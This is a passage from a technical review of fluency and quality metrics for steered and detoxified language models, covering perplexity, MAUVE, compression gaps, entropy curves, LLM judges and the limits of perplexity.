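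Macocco and colleagues then averaged the judge's scores for each of the 48 combinations of model and intervention (counting no intervention as one) and compared the averages with simpler measures. Perplexity, computed with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency. The type-token ratio, the share of a text's words that are distinct, had a correlation of 0.81. The similarity between a text and its prompt also correlated fairly well with fluency, probably because texts that loop tend to ignore the prompt.

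Measures that take little compute could also replace the judge's other scores. Similarity to the concept's name correlated at 0.97 with the judge's score for whether the concept was present, and a small toxicity classifier correlated at 0.96 with the judge's toxicity score.

Five published texts help to explain the result for perplexity:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
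| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A factual sentence about London's population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop has the best score, and a grammatical question has the worst. The question is unusual and too short to give the scorer much context. Perplexity can therefore be low for plain prose or a loop, and high for original writing or gibberish. Because each end contains both fluent and disfluent text, the effects cancel out in a correlation between perplexity and fluency.

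Another likely reason is that the 48 averages mix base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models wrote shorter texts with richer vocabulary and higher perplexity, and the judge gave nearly all of those texts top marks for fluency. That alone would weaken the expected link between low perplexity and fluency, and strengthen the link between fluency and type-token ratio, which rises as texts get shorter. Separate correlations for the two kinds of model would show how much of each result comes from mixing them.

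Type-token ratio measures repetition, so a hundred different words in random order would get a perfect score. It worked here because steering damaged the text mainly by making it repetitive, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler harm. The fluency correlations also come only from adding a concept, so they may not hold for detoxification.

### MAUVE

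Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed comparing a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. A model can go wrong by writing things that people wouldn't, or by failing to write things that they would. KL divergence can measure either error, depending on its direction, but it is infinite if one source never produces something that the other does. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each source with a mixture of the two. With $P$ for human text and $G$ for the model's output, the mixture is

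$$A_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)G$$

and each value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

$$\left(e^{-5D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,A_\lambda)},\; e^{-5D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,A_\lambda)}\right)$$

The first coordinate falls when the model writes text that people wouldn't, and the second falls when it leaves out text that people write. MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points form. (The 5 only spreads the scores over a convenient range.)

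In the invented example from earlier, people use four possible outputs with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model collapses onto the first output, its generated-text perplexity improves from 3.60 to 2.50. An equal mixture of the model and people has probabilities 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The model's divergence from this mixture is 0.36 and people's is 0.19, which gives the point (0.17, 0.38) on MAUVE's curve, whereas a perfect match gives (1, 1). The collapse therefore lowers the MAUVE score even though it improves perplexity.

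Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts, so Pillutla and colleagues used clusters. They turned 5,000 human and 5,000 generated texts into embeddings with GPT-2 Large, sorted them all into 500 clusters of similar texts, and treated each source's share of a cluster as its probability. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| How GPT-2 XL chose its words | Distance from human perplexity | MAUVE |
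|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 11.3 | 0.02 |
| Plain sampling | 19.3 | 0.88 |
| Nucleus sampling | 1.5 | 0.94 |
| Random words first, then words chosen to match human perplexity | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The last row comes from a method designed to give bad text a good perplexity score. It fills the first 15% of the text with random tokens, then picks each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to that of human text. Aiming for human perplexity, as Holtzman and colleagues advise, is better than treating every fall as an improvement, but terrible text can match human perplexity almost exactly.

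Pillutla and colleagues also asked crowdworkers which of two continuations seemed more human. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the rank correlation with people's choices was 0.952 for MAUVE and 0.810 for the gap between the text's perplexity and that of human text. With only eight points, a few swaps in the ranking would account for the difference, but MAUVE also correlated better with judgments of how interesting and sensible the text was.

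MAUVE scores depend on the number of texts. Franca and Tong found that every model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and that one model fell from fourth place to eighth as the number grew. *SOL* (2026) reports that the score was still unstable at 5,000 texts with the usual number of clusters. Pillutla and colleagues had found nearly identical rankings with 100 to 5,000 clusters, but their comparison included greedy decoding, which is easy to tell apart from the rest, and methods that perform similarly are harder to rank.

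The choice of embedding matters even more. When Franca and Tong applied MAUVE and three other distances to the same embeddings, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. When they switched to a different embedding model, one diffusion model dropped from second place to ninth. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that MAUVE with its standard GPT-2 embeddings can also miss errors near the start or middle of a text, and *SOL* confirmed this by putting random tokens at the beginning. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that clusters respond to damaged syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface error. So MAUVE is better at comparing content and style than at finding small mistakes.

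The main obstacle to using MAUVE in safety work is finding suitable human text to compare with the model's. Macocco and colleagues decided against it because they would have needed human writing about every concept in every style a model might use. A study of refusals would similarly need human answers to harmful requests. Even with suitable text, some of a detoxified model's distance from human writing would be intentional, because the model should write fewer insults than people do.

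### Compression in both directions

Franca and Tong's compression test, which uses one compressor fitted to human text and one fitted to the model's, does not need embeddings. Each compressor learns from half of the texts from its source and then stops, because otherwise it would adapt to whatever text it was given and the difference between the two would shrink. Let $q_P(x)$ and $q_G(x)$ be the probabilities that the human and model compressors give a text $x$. On the other half of the texts, two gaps measure the extra bits per byte that the wrong compressor needs:

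$$\text{coverage gap} = \frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{human}} \log_2\frac{q_P(x)}{q_G(x)}}{\text{bytes of human text}}, \qquad \text{fidelity gap} = \frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{model}} \log_2\frac{q_G(x)}{q_P(x)}}{\text{bytes of model text}}$$

A large coverage gap suggests that the model misses some of the range of human writing, and a large fidelity gap suggests that it produces text people wouldn't write. Plaid's gaps were small and similar, at 0.085 and 0.075. The cycle of 400 tokens had a coverage gap of 5.94, while no trained model's was above 0.48.

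The average of the two gaps is a less reliable test of fluency. Franca and Tong report that all four of their programs do substantially worse on it than every trained model, but the program that copies random words into the second half of the text scored 0.479, only slightly worse than the trained model CoBit-M at 0.456. The compressors use at most two and a half characters of context, so they mostly capture spelling and short words. Real words in a meaningless order can therefore score almost like normal text.

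### Curves of entropy and perplexity

Pynadath and colleagues still use perplexity but measure it at many temperatures. Each temperature gives a word entropy and a generated-text perplexity, and these pairs form a curve for each model.

In an invented example, model A has a perplexity of 60 and an entropy of 5.6, while model B has a perplexity of 45 and an entropy of 5.4. B's better perplexity might come only from its lower entropy. If lowering A's temperature until its entropy is also 5.4 brings its perplexity down to 40, A is closer to the scorer by $\log(45/40)$, or about 0.12 nats per token. This is because log perplexity is the sum of entropy and divergence from the scorer, so when the entropies are equal, any difference in log perplexity is a difference in divergence. If A's perplexity is lower than B's at every entropy, A is closer to the scorer throughout.

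Pynadath and colleagues measured the word entropy of human texts from OpenWebText to decide which part of the curve matters. The average was 5.43, and the middle half of the texts fell between 5.37 and 5.55. The curves of real models can cross. A diffusion model called Duo did best when the researchers matched models at human entropy, while another, CANDI, did best at human perplexity. *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares models at whichever temperature brings their word entropy closest to 5.44, and repeats the comparison with three scorers. Its error bars leave out the uncertainty from choosing the temperature, so close results may be less certain than they look.

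The method assumes that the scorer is a good substitute for human text, that generated-text perplexity ranks models correctly by cross-entropy, and that word entropy ranks them correctly by the true entropy of their output. The third assumption is doubtful. Pynadath and colleagues defend it by arguing that word entropy approximates an upper limit on true entropy, but two models with the same upper limit can have very different true entropies. The 400-token cycle is an extreme case, with high word entropy but zero true entropy, because every text is the same. The assumption is safer for models that are similar and have not collapsed.

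For left-to-right models, which include most models that researchers detoxify, replacing word entropy with log self-perplexity can remove this problem. The divergence that the curves compare would still rise very little if a model stopped giving whole kinds of answer, so a good curve doesn't show that the model still gives every kind. It also doesn't show that text the scorer rates as likely is well written.

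### Language models as judges

A capable language model can judge a text's fluency directly. Franca and Tong asked four models to compare full-length texts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Three of the four ranked all the word-list programs below every trained diffusion model. Nemotron, which has 550 billion parameters, ranked the fixed cycle last.

The fourth, MiniMax-M3, rated 93% of its comparisons as ties, compared with only 22% for Nemotron. This was nearly always because it rated both texts bad. Its rankings were close to random as a result, and it put the program that draws from 64 common tokens in third place. A judge needs testing on texts of the quality it will compare, since one that works well on good answers may fail to distinguish between bad ones.

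Nine people also compared 35-word openings from the 12 trained models and from human text. Their rankings correlated at 0.67 with Nemotron's. They rated two of the diffusion models above human text, whereas Nemotron put human text far ahead. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the people made only 300 usable comparisons. They also saw too little of each text to tell whether it stayed coherent, which the judges could do.

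Judges have biases too. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) summarizes evidence that they can change their choice when the answers are reordered, and that they tend to favour long answers. They also tend to favour their own writing. This is hard to measure because a judge's own answers may really be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores that judges gave their own answers with more trustworthy scores for the same answers. It found some self-preference in both base and post-trained models, and less when the researchers rewrote all the answers in one style. Macocco and colleagues reduced this risk by using a judge from a different family than the models they tested.

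A judge that prefers predictable text could share some of perplexity's faults. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gave a judge answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge slightly favoured the more predictable answer, but perplexity explained only a small part of its choices.

Judges that see one text or one pair at a time can't detect repetition across a collection, so a diversity measure is still necessary however good the judge is. Nemotron ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models, although CoBit-M's texts shared far more wording with one another than any other trained model's did.

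### What perplexity still detects

Among Franca and Tong's 12 trained models, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron. Adding the four word-list programs reduced this to 0.46. So perplexity can rank models by fluency fairly well when none of them produces degenerate text that is easy for the scorer to predict. Steering often produces such text, which helps explain why Macocco and colleagues found no correlation.

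Very high perplexity is also a good reason to look at the text. Lu and colleagues tested task arithmetic, which subtracts the effect of toxic training from a model's weights. At one setting, OPT-6.7B had a perplexity of 25.81, LLaMA2-7B had 72.77 and Falcon-7B had 275.51. A setting that is tolerable for one model can evidently wreck another, and measuring perplexity is a quick way to detect this that takes little compute.

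It can also prevent a false alarm about safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* fine-tuned four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on harmless tasks, including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. The models then received 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged their responses.

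After the models were trained on ARC, the share of responses that Llama Guard marked harmful rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen-8B. But many of the responses were just single letters, because the models had learned to answer everything that way. Llama Guard marked many of these unsafe, although a lone letter can't help anyone do harm. GPT-2 gave the incoherent answers high perplexity, and the paper recommends always reporting perplexity with safety scores. Without it, a researcher could conclude that a model had become less safe when it had actually lost the ability to answer coherently.

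However, high perplexity doesn't prove that text is bad. A polite continuation of a hateful prompt may have high perplexity because the scoring model considers a hateful one more likely. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports 109% higher perplexity for its method than for DExperts, yet people rated its text at least as fluent. The paper attributes most of the increase to incoherent responses to toxic prompts, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, perplexity agreed with human judgments: their method had lower perplexity than DExperts, and people found its text more fluent.

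### Predictable but wrong

Fluent text can still be wrong, and held-out perplexity can miss this even when every question has a known answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers common model designs. If such a model copies a very long string correctly and with great confidence, changing one digit hardly changes its predictions, because that digit is a tiny part of the input. Given the changed string, the model still writes the original.

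Perplexity averages surprise over a whole string, so when a model gets only one digit wrong, the error's effect disappears as the string gets longer. If the model is certain about the original string, its log perplexity on a copy with one digit changed approaches zero. In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B was asked to copy a string of zeros and a version that ended in a one. As the strings grew, the model's probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed, while its perplexity on that string moved closer to its perplexity on the all-zero string. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

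Averaging is not the only cause. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each always gives its chosen answer the same probability:

| Model | Accuracy | Probability of its chosen answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.6 | 1.74 |
| B | 80% | 0.8 | 1.65 |
| C | 91% | 0.999 | 1.86 |

Perplexity ranks the least accurate model first and the most accurate last. B beats A because A assigns too little probability to its many right answers. C does badly because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001 whenever it makes a mistake.

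Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect by training a small model to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps and compared each copy's perplexity with its accuracy. On strings as long as those in training, up to 16 digits, the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.
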